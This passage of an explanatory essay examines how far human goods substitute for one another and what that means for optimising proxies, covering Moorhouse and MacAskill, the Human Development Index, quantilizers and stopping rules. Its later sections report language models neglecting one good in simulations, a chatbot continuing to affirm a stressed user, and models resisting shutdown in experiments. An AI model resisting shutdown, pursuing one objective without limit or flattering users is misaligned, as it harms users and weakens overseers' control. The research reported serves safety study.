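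All three cases also concern the complete absence of something. Suppose x is friendship, y is fun, and V is x + y if anyone is conscious and zero otherwise. Someone with these values would agree that an unconscious universe is worthless, but would happily accept twice the friendship and no fun. Consciousness belongs to Armstrong's class of goods that are necessary for anything else to have value, but this does not show that fun belongs to it too.

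Some goods may also seem essential only because they help people get other things. A reader of *On the fragility of values*, an essay that partly disagrees with Yudkowsky, suggested that people value autonomy for what it brings them. If so, leaving autonomy out of a list of ultimate goals would make no difference. The reader added that things can be plentiful without anyone maximising them, as carbon dioxide is today.

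Yudkowsky anticipates this reply in the case of boredom. He accepts that boredom evolved because it was useful, but argues that a machine needs only limited exploration, so most possible machines would look for good options for a while and then repeat the best one they found. If he is right, something people want for its own sake will survive as a by-product only while it is useful to the machine.

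### What counts as a small error

Critics doubt that realistic errors would leave out something as important as consciousness. A person describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a machine that learns from photographs of faces will usually include them. If machines learn values in a similar way, their errors may be slight differences of emphasis. Defenders reply that producing a typical face is much easier than finding the image that a system rates as most face-like. When researchers search for the images that most strongly activate part of a neural network, they often get meaningless noise.

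Both sides may be right, because the harm from an error depends on how hard the machine optimises and whether people can correct it. Yudkowsky's example of a universe full of paperclips is less useful for judging small errors, because a goal of making paperclips is not a slightly wrong version of human values.

*On the fragility of values* describes one sense in which even complementary values are robust. Suppose a machine maximises U + W, where U is the correct measure of value and W is any other measure that stays between 0 and 1. It would never give up more than one point of U, because W can rise by at most one point. If the best feasible state has a U of 100, the machine achieves at least 99. The essay concludes that values are fairly robust once somebody has spelled them out, and that the initial definition is the fragile stage.

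Leaving out a good is a different kind of error. If V is the smaller of x and y and a designer forgets y, the proxy's description differs from V's by only one term, but its value can be far from V's. The dispute about fragility is therefore partly about which errors designers and machines are likely to make.

### Value as a product of factors

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) extend the argument to futures that most people would welcome. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy people, wide personal freedom, no war and very little suffering. Its citizens might still mistreat digital minds, for example, or have a mistaken idea of wellbeing. A future full of machines in constant bliss could be excellent if only pleasant experience matters, but it might lose almost everything of value if knowledge, friendship and beauty matter too.

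*No Easy Eutopia* suggests that the value of a world, V, may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones would then fall far short of the best because it lacks diversity, as would a world of very diverse, happy, engineered drones because it lacks autonomy. In the paper's toy model, V is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, V averages only about 0.03, although each factor averages 0.5.

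The table compares the product with two other ways of combining the same five factors. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product. The benchmark in each row is the 99.9th-percentile future, which only one in a thousand beats.

| How the factors combine | V at the 99.9th percentile | V at the 75th percentile | Futures worth at least half the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.87 | 0.59 | 69% |
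| Geometric mean | 0.86 | 0.51 | 41% |
| Product | 0.48 | 0.034 | 1.6% |

Complementarity explains only part of the difference between the top and bottom rows. The product and the geometric mean rank all futures in the same order, so the factors are equally complementary in both. But a future at the 75th percentile is worth 59% of the benchmark under the geometric mean and only 7% under the product. Raising every factor from 0.5 to 1 doubles the geometric mean and multiplies the product by 32. The toy model therefore assumes strongly increasing returns to improving everything at once, as well as complementarity.

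Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value by the gambles that are worth taking, so multiplying the factors affects which gambles someone should accept. Suppose all five factors are certain to be 0.6, which gives a product of 0.078. Someone who accepts the product should give up that future for a 10% chance of a perfect one and a 90% chance of extinction, because the gamble is worth 0.1. Under the geometric mean, the gamble is still worth 0.1 but the certain future is worth 0.6. A person could therefore consider happiness, freedom and diversity all essential and still refuse the gamble.

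The toy model also assumes that the factors are independent and can fall to zero. A society that reasons well would probably do well on many factors at once. If the five factors were always equal, the average of V would be 1/6, more than five times as high as with independent factors. Moorhouse makes the general point in the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay. If no factor could fall below 0.8, V could not fall below about 0.33.

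Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an example from ordinary life. Someone whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression may have a level of wellbeing closer to the median than to the best lives. This claim is plausible, and easier to judge than one about the whole future. But depression also stops people enjoying their friends and work. The example may show only that one good helps to produce others, in which case V could still be a plain sum of what the person enjoys.

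In the discussion of the summary, the researcher Carl Shulman raised a problem for people who want to act on the view that value is extremely fragile. If V is the product of very many factors, most of them will still be wrong after any attempt to help. Raising the future's value from a ten-billionth of the best possible value to a billionth is a tenfold improvement, but the future is still almost worthless by comparison with the best. Shulman therefore thinks more is at stake if value is less fragile. MacAskill replied that he agreed if there are a hundred factors but was less sure if there are five.

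### Value that levels off

Values can also be non-linear in the total amount of good things, whatever the mix. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the view that value grows in proportion to resources with the view that it levels off. They estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on the first view an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value.

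They also expect a few uses of resources to produce far more value than almost all the others. As tentative evidence, they cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Intensity is not the same as value, and memories of two experiences are weak evidence about what an advanced civilisation could create. But if a few uses are in fact that much better, a proxy that directs resources to the wrong use could lose nearly all the achievable value, even if V is a plain sum.

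Linear values also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, and many people reject this. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say their own intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia even when the chance of the best future is 10%. This intuition suggests that human values level off, though they conclude that it is mistaken.

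If value does level off as the total amount of good grows, some proxies become safer. Suppose value V is g/(g + 1), where g is the amount of good in the world, measured in utopian star systems. A civilisation with enough resources for 1,000 such systems follows a bad proxy, wastes 99% of those resources, and ends up with 10 systems. V is then 0.91 instead of 0.999, a loss of about 9%. If V were linear in g, the loss would be 99%.

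Moorhouse and MacAskill think few plausible views give this protection. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, including any distant civilisations, humanity's share is probably so small that V is nearly linear over the range people can affect. For the protection to hold, the ceiling would have to apply only to the difference humanity makes, and they think that view has serious problems.

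The result then depends on how V counts bad things. Let b be the amount of bad, in the same units as g. If people value good and bad separately, V might be g/(g + 1) − b/(b + 1). A civilisation that spans 10²² stars and has one star system's worth of bad then scores about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it loses half the achievable value by using one part in 10²² of its resources badly.

If people subtract the bad from the good first, the same civilisation scores almost 1. But then a million galaxies of misery and the good things elsewhere that exactly balance them have a total value of zero, and adding a single utopian star system raises V to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a tiny addition could make so much difference.

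One reader of the summary proposed a view that avoids this jump, in which V is people's average welfare multiplied by a function of population size that levels off. MacAskill replied that philosophers already call this a variable-value view, and that it would probably favour early extinction, because a larger population adds less and less value to a good future but keeps adding to the harm in a bad one.

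When people are unsure which view is right and average across the views, the result depends on how they put the views on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with one linear view and two that level off, each with a one-third probability. If extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1 on every view, the common-sense utopia averages about 0.53. Other ways of matching the scales give the linear view much more influence and can reverse the choice between a safe plan and an ambitious one.

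These arguments bear on how far people should gamble with the future, but they leave open whether one good can replace another.

### The Human Development Index

When the United Nations Development Programme designed the Human Development Index, it had to decide how far one good could substitute for another. The index gives each country scores for life expectancy, education and income per person, and combines them into a single number. Before 2010 this number was the arithmetic mean of the three scores, so a gain in one score made up for an equal loss in another, however low that score already was.

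The 2010 edition replaced this average with the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores, which extends the square root of xy to three goods. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.63 under the old formula and 0.43 under the new one. A country with 0.6 on all three gets 0.6 under both. The change therefore moves the unbalanced country from above the balanced one to below it.

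The economist Martin Ravallion, who directed the World Bank's development research group, criticised the result in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). He argued that the new formula greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries, relative to rich ones, and that most users would not notice.

Suppose a poor country scores 0.6 for longevity and 0.1 for income. If its income score rises to 0.11, its longevity score can fall to about 0.545 without lowering the geometric mean. Under the old average, it could fall only to 0.59. In a rich country that scores 0.9 for both, a rise of 0.01 in the income score makes up for a fall of about 0.01 in the longevity score under either formula.

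The new index gives longevity a low weight in poor countries because it treats the scores as complements. The scarcest good then counts most, and in a poor country that is often income. People who like how the index penalises a very low score may dislike the low value it puts on a year of life in the poorest countries, but both follow from the same formula.

Ravallion also found that the new index values extra schooling at many times its economic returns. This is less clearly a fault, because schooling can be worth more to people than the income it brings.

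Francisco Rodriguez defended the Human Development Index (HDI) by arguing that such trade-offs are irrelevant to it, and that it is incorrect to calculate the money values they imply. But he also agreed that the old index was deficient because its trade-offs were constant. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found these positions hard to reconcile. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, argued that people need to know the trade-offs in any composite index to assess and use it, and noted that the HDI has influenced policymakers in developing countries. Ravallion has the stronger case, because a government that tries to raise its score will act on those trade-offs whether or not the designers intended them.

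Ravallion preferred another family of indices, developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that these indices have more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but produce less sensible rankings. It traces each fault to particular assumptions and shows how to build an index without them. People may therefore favour one formula when judging small trade-offs and another when judging whole countries.

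The change in the index is some evidence that experts find perfect substitution hard to accept. It is weak evidence for any particular degree of complementarity, because a geometric mean is a convenient formula rather than an estimate of how people trade off health against income.

### What surveys can measure

Researchers can ask people about trade-offs directly, for example by having them choose between a year with slightly more friendship and a year with slightly more fun. The answers show the rate at which people would trade one for the other, starting from the lives they have now.

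In the school's formula for V, people at (5, 5) would trade the two goods one for one whatever the value of r, so answers from people with balanced lives cannot be used to estimate r. At (6, 4), one unit of the scarcer good is worth 1 unit of the other if value is linear, 1.22 units if r is 0.5, and 1.5 units if V is the square root of xy. A careful survey could distinguish these cases. But even exact answers for every mixture between (4, 6) and (6, 4) would not determine V at (10, 0), because people might trade the goods one for one throughout that range and still consider life worthless if one of them ran out.

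Economists face the same limit when they estimate whether consumption can replace natural goods. One method is to ask rich and poor households how much they would pay for a little more of something such as a protected wetland, and compare their answers. If V follows the same formula and everyone enjoys the same amount of nature, economists can calculate the elasticity of substitution from the answers. A household that consumes twice as much would pay about 41% more if the elasticity is 2, twice as much if it is 1, and four times as much if it is 0.5. But all these households have some nature, so their answers can't show whether any amount of consumption would make up for having none. Rich and poor households may also differ in their tastes.

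Studies of income and life satisfaction are even less informative about complementarity. Suppose reported satisfaction follows the logarithm of income, rising by the same amount each time income doubles. Two very different households would fit this pattern. The household in the earlier shopping model has a V that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the amounts of each good. If it divides its budget well, its V is the logarithm of its income plus a constant. The second household treats the goods as perfect substitutes, and its V is the logarithm of the total amount it buys. If all the goods have the same price, its V also follows the logarithm of income.

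Doubling income adds 0.69 to V in both households. But if one good disappears and each household spends the money on the others, the first household's loss is unlimited, while the second loses nothing. The old Human Development Index resembled the second household's values in that it gave extra income diminishing returns, by counting income on a logarithmic scale, but still treated its three scores as perfect substitutes.

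Better evidence would come from people who have almost none of one good and plenty of others, such as wealthy people in constant pain or prisoners in comfortable isolation. Researchers could ask them what, if anything, would make up for what they lack. The answers would need careful interpretation, because people adapt to their circumstances. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who get what they wanted tend to reset their expectations and see new room for improvement. People who have lost something may lower their expectations and report that they are satisfied with a life they would once have considered intolerable.

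## Whether knowing the shape of value makes optimisation safe

If researchers established how far one human good can replace another, they could build that knowledge into a machine's objective, which is the last of Armstrong's four conditions. This remedy fits his diagnosis that people fear proxies because the proxies are linear and their values are not. It does little for someone who thinks the danger comes from forgotten goods, which require a way to correct the proxy, or from rare large errors, which require weaker optimisation.

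### Building diminishing returns into the objective

Suppose V is the square root of xy, so the two goods matter equally, but the machine that divides the school's ten hours weights them 60:40. The table shows how it divides the hours under different assumptions about r, the number that determines how easily one good replaces the other.

| Assumed r | Hours for each good | V | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
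| −1 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 4.97 | 0.5% |
| 0 (correct) | 6 and 4 | 4.90 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 6.9 and 3.1 | 4.62 | 8% |
| 0.75 | 8.4 and 1.6 | 3.71 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 9.8 and 0.2 | 1.29 | 74% |
| 1 (linear) | 10 and 0 | 0 | 100% |

The machine sets the ratio of x to y by raising the ratio of its weights, 1.5, to the power of the elasticity of substitution. If r is 0, the elasticity is 1 and the ratio stays at 1.5. If r is 0.9, the elasticity is 10 and the ratio is about 58. The same mistake about the weights therefore loses almost none of the value when the machine uses the correct shape of V, but most of it when the machine treats V as nearly linear.

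However, the machine that assumes r = 0.9 already accounts for diminishing returns. It loses 74% because it has the rate wrong. The reader of Armstrong's 2019 post who asked how a machine could learn the exact rate warned that a wrong one could cause a slightly milder form of the original failure. They also doubted that averaging over several candidate rates would help, because candidates whose returns diminish slowly would probably dominate the average. Armstrong replied that the machine should rescale the candidates to prevent this.

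Suppose the machine has 10,000 units to divide between two goods, in amounts x and y, and assigns equal probability to two candidates for V. One is 0.6√x + 0.4√y, and the other is the same sum with powers of 0.9 instead of square roots. Maximising the first candidate alone would give the second good 31% of the units, and maximising the other would give it 1.7%. Maximising a plain average of the two gives it 2.6%, because powers of 0.9 produce much larger numbers. If the machine first rescales both candidates so that the best feasible state scores 1 on each, the second good gets about 18%. If V is really the square root of xy, rescaling reduces the loss from 68% to 24%. That is still a large loss, partly because the goods are worse substitutes than either candidate implies.

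A designer who is unsure of r has some reason to assume too much complementarity. If V is 0.6x + 0.4y and the machine has the right weights but assumes r = 0, it again splits the hours 6 to 4. V is then 5.2 out of a possible 6, a loss of 13%. The loss from this mistake is never more than about 17% with two goods and the right weights, but it can be far larger with many goods. Suppose V is linear, one good has a tenth of the total weight, and 900 others share the rest equally. A machine that assumes r = 0 spreads its budget over all of them and loses 89% of the best feasible value.

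No assumption about r protects a good that the machine's objective leaves out. If the second good has a weight of zero, the machine ends at (10, 0) in every row of the table.

### Whether language models keep goods in balance

Stating the shape of value in an objective helps only if the machine acts on it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps in each of several text-only simulations, and could see its full history of actions and rewards.

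In one simulation, the model collected up to ten units per step and divided them between two goods, starting from totals of 110 and 120. The reward for each good was logarithmic, and a separate penalty grew with the gap between the totals. The model was told that each further unit of a good would earn less. Keeping the totals close was best by every measure, so the model could not gain by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

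Both models nevertheless tended to pursue one good and neglect the other. After seven steps of one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost evened out the totals, at 149 and 151. But it kept favouring the first good, and from the eleventh step it put all ten units there, finishing with 1,076 and 154. By the simulation's formulas, the run earned about three quarters of the logarithmic reward available from an even division. In the final step, the model earned 0.9 points for the first good and incurred a penalty of 460. The same ten units would have earned 6.3 points in the second good.

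In a second simulation, the models had to keep two independent levels close to a target of 100. Both models largely succeeded when there was only one level to control, but with two they often pushed one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept adding to the second level, raising the amount by five units each time, until the level was almost 11,000 above the target. The penalty was then about 110,000 points per step, compared with the roughly 300 points the model earned for what it consumed.

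When Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta added a sentence to the first simulation saying that balance was beneficial, performance improved, but some runs still failed. In one of these, GPT-4o mini started with an even split and was putting everything into the second good by the sixth step. They report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models that start to behave this way usually don't recover.

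These results show that a model can fail to act on diminishing returns even when its instructions describe them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked for patterns in the logs by hand and published no overall failure rates, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens. Some runs succeeded from start to finish. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest is that developers train models on a simple sum of rewards, which might teach a model that it can safely concentrate on one objective. Another is that models copy the pattern of their own recent actions. The Claude run fits the second explanation better. From the fourth step to the eighth, the model raised the first good's share by one unit per step, from 5 to 9, and continued after the totals were almost equal. A model that valued the goods linearly would have had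 no reason to change its allocation gradually.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose plan a stricter test with complementary goods, such as left and right shoes. The sum of two logarithms already makes goods complementary, but in the existing test both totals start above 100 and can't fall, which limits how much neglecting one good can lower the score. If only the smaller total had counted, the Claude run would have scored 154, compared with 615 for an even division.

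*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a later study of long tasks, suggests other reasons for such failures. It reports that success falls geometrically with the number of steps a model takes, and that the number of steps matters more than the length of the text the model has to read. For example, a model that handles each step correctly 99% of the time gets through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. This helps to explain why models fail late in a task, but random mistakes would not push a level in the same direction for dozens of steps.

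*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes how agents can lose their early instructions when they compress their records to save space. A rule that has not mattered for a long time looks unimportant until the agent breaks it. An instruction to balance several goods could disappear this way. This can't explain the failures in the simulations above, because those models always had the full history.

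A model can also behave well at almost every step and still do irreversible damage. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes language-model agents that share a fishery for up to 120 rounds. In one kind of collapse, the agents take almost exactly half the fish in ordinary rounds, which is the sustainable amount, but then divide the whole stock among themselves in a single round and leave almost nothing to regrow. The fishery has only one good, so this doesn't test whether agents balance several goods, but running out of a necessary good could cause the same sudden loss.

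### Correcting the proxy along the way

People could instead keep the proxy incomplete and limit what the machine does to the goods the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways of doing this, assuming that V never has increasing returns and that the feasible set is convex.

The first is to require the machine to hold every omitted good at its current level. If the proxy values the remaining goods correctly given those levels, any rise in the proxy raises V by the same amount. This prevents the harm but can prevent most of the benefit too. In the recommender example, revenue and quality started at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. Holding diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the budget's 100 units, and the other two are already split between revenue and quality in the best way. V therefore stays at 16, although the best state is worth 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell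 also acknowledge that it would be hard to make a machine avoid affecting a large and unknown set of goods.

The second is for people to check on the machine at regular intervals and either give it a new proxy or switch it off. If the machine can waste resources, the only plan that rules out a loss is to switch it off immediately, which also rules out any gain.

If the machine wastes nothing, people can keep V rising by rebuilding the proxy at each check from the most sensitive goods, meaning those that currently add the most to V per unit of budget. This works if people check often enough relative to how fast the machine changes the world. V rises until the goods in the proxy are no more sensitive than the most sensitive good outside it.

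Combining the two methods leads to the best feasible state. At each check, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive goods, and the machine holds all the others constant. In the recommender, the first proxy could include revenue and diversity. Maximising it brings both to 5 and raises V from 16 to 18. A second proxy with quality and well-being then brings those to 5 as well, raising V to 20.

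Neth objects that this requires measurements that people lacked, which is why they used a proxy. The company left out diversity and well-being because they were hard to measure, but each of the new proxies includes one of them. People would also have to measure V to work out the sensitivities, and measure the other goods to make sure the machine held them constant.

This is a strong objection to relying on the guarantee, but a rough version of the method needs less information. People can often tell which good is running short without being able to measure V. When the machine with weights of 60:40 has split the hours 6 to 4, an extra unit of the second good is worth 1.5 units of the first. The pupils could say they want more of the second good, and the school could correct the weights without knowing r. But this works only for goods that somebody thinks to ask about. Neth accepts that changing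 the proxy over time can sometimes prevent failure. He also says that using several proxies at once helps but can still miss goods that nobody can measure.

### Stopping in time

Someone who can't improve the proxy can still stop optimising it before it does harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised randomly chosen proxies in a wide range of small decision problems. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. They also proposed a rule for stopping early and proved that it avoids the fall.

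Their geometric picture suggests how such a rule could work for the school with a linear V. Suppose the school knows only that the direction in which V rises fastest is within 30 degrees of the direction in which its proxy rises fastest. While it has idle hours, it can move in the proxy's direction, which must also raise V. Once the school reaches the frontier, it can only move along it, at about 72 degrees to the proxy's direction. That could be more than 90 degrees from V's direction, in which case V would fall, so the school stops.

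In the earlier example, V was 0.4x + 0.6y and the proxy was x + 0.5y. The school would stop at about (5.3, 4.7), where V is 4.9, instead of continuing to (10, 0), where V is 4. But if V had been 0.6x + 0.4y, the school would get about 5.1 by stopping there and 6 by continuing. A cautious rule gives up the gains from proxies that turn out to be good. It also needs a limit on how wrong the proxy can be, and if V is curved, the direction in which V rises fastest changes from one state to another.

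Neth suggests a rule that needs less information. Under this rule, people optimise the best proxy they have, stop if things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. They only have to know whether V is rising or falling. The rule doesn't guarantee any improvement, since V may fall from the start. People who stop at the first fall may also never reach the best state.

It can also fail if harm takes time to appear. Suppose V is the square root of xy and the school starts at (2, 8), moving 0.1 hours to test preparation each week. V peaks after 30 weeks, at (5, 5). A school that notices the fall immediately loses almost nothing. If the fall takes 30 weeks to become visible, the school stops at about (8.1, 1.9), where V is 3.9, slightly lower than at the start. If it takes 50 weeks, the school reaches (10, 0), where V is 0, before it sees any fall. Because the goods are complementary,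 the last few weeks, which are the ones a delay adds, do the most harm.

Delays of this kind are likely when the goal is people's well-being. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for well-being, points out that effects on well-being are delayed and hard to observe at scale. Developers therefore train on signals that arrive quickly, such as engagement. The paper also describes a reported conversation in which a user asked for sanity checks and admitted to growing stress, but the chatbot kept building on the same story. A system that rewards agreement may fail to act on a warning even when it arrives early.

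Neth adds that people may not know why V is falling. The proxy might be doing good while a natural disaster or a hostile group makes things worse, and stopping would then remove a benefit. The rule also assumes that an AI system will let people switch it off. Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, although it is unclear how much of this was role-play. Neth still considers this problem easier than finding the best proxy for every state.

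### Choosing from the top instead of the very top

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a way to limit harm without detecting it. A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those people usually take, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is one tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of an ordinary choice. In general, the limit is 1/q times.

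The limit applies whatever the proxy omits and however the goods combine, so the designer doesn't need to know the shape of V. Suppose one ordinary timetable in a million is disastrous. Choosing at random from the top 1% raises the chance of picking a disastrous one to at most one in 10,000, even if every disastrous timetable has an excellent score. A maximiser is certain to pick a disastrous timetable if it has the highest score.

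Picking at random from a broader set of high-scoring options brings a smaller gain when the proxy is good. Suppose the ministry that chose among teaching methods picks at random from the top tenth instead of the top one in 10,000. The average V of its choice is then 1.7 points lower if the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, but 1.2 points higher if they follow a power law.

This protection depends on how harmful ordinary behaviour already is. If ordinary advice slightly weakens people's judgement over several years, advice from the top tenth may do ten times as much damage and still be within the limit. The protection also weakens with repetition, because the limits multiply. If a machine makes ten choices in sequence, each from the top half, the limit on harm from the whole sequence is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the ordinary level. If V is a sum of logarithms and an ordinary choice has any chance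 of leaving one good at zero, the expected harm is already infinite, so a limit of ten times that amount offers no protection.

Marklund and colleagues use a related limit, penalising the machine in their model for departing from the policies it would choose with no information about what people want. A designer would still have to find the right penalty, and one that is too weak allows the harmful optimisation it is meant to prevent.

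The designer of an aspiration-based agent gives it a target for the proxy, and the agent chooses a plan that is expected to meet the target instead of maximising. If the school's proxy is tested knowledge and its target is 7, the school has no reason to go on to (10, 0). If V is the square root of xy, then V is 4.6 at (7, 3), so the school loses 8% of the best feasible value there, compared with all of it at (10, 0).

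This protection depends on the target and on how the agent chooses among the plans that meet it. A target of 10 would lead to the same state as maximising. A target of 7 permits (7, 3), but it also permits (7, 0), where the school wastes three hours. If the target applies to the expected score, a gamble can meet it too. A plan with a 70% chance of (10, 0) and a 30% chance of (0, 10) has an expected score of 7, but V is zero either way. The designer could rule out such gambles by limiting how much the score may vary, and could tell the agent to prefer plans that change little else. Neither rule requires knowing the exact shape of V, but the second again requires a way to measure changes in goods that the proxy leaves out.
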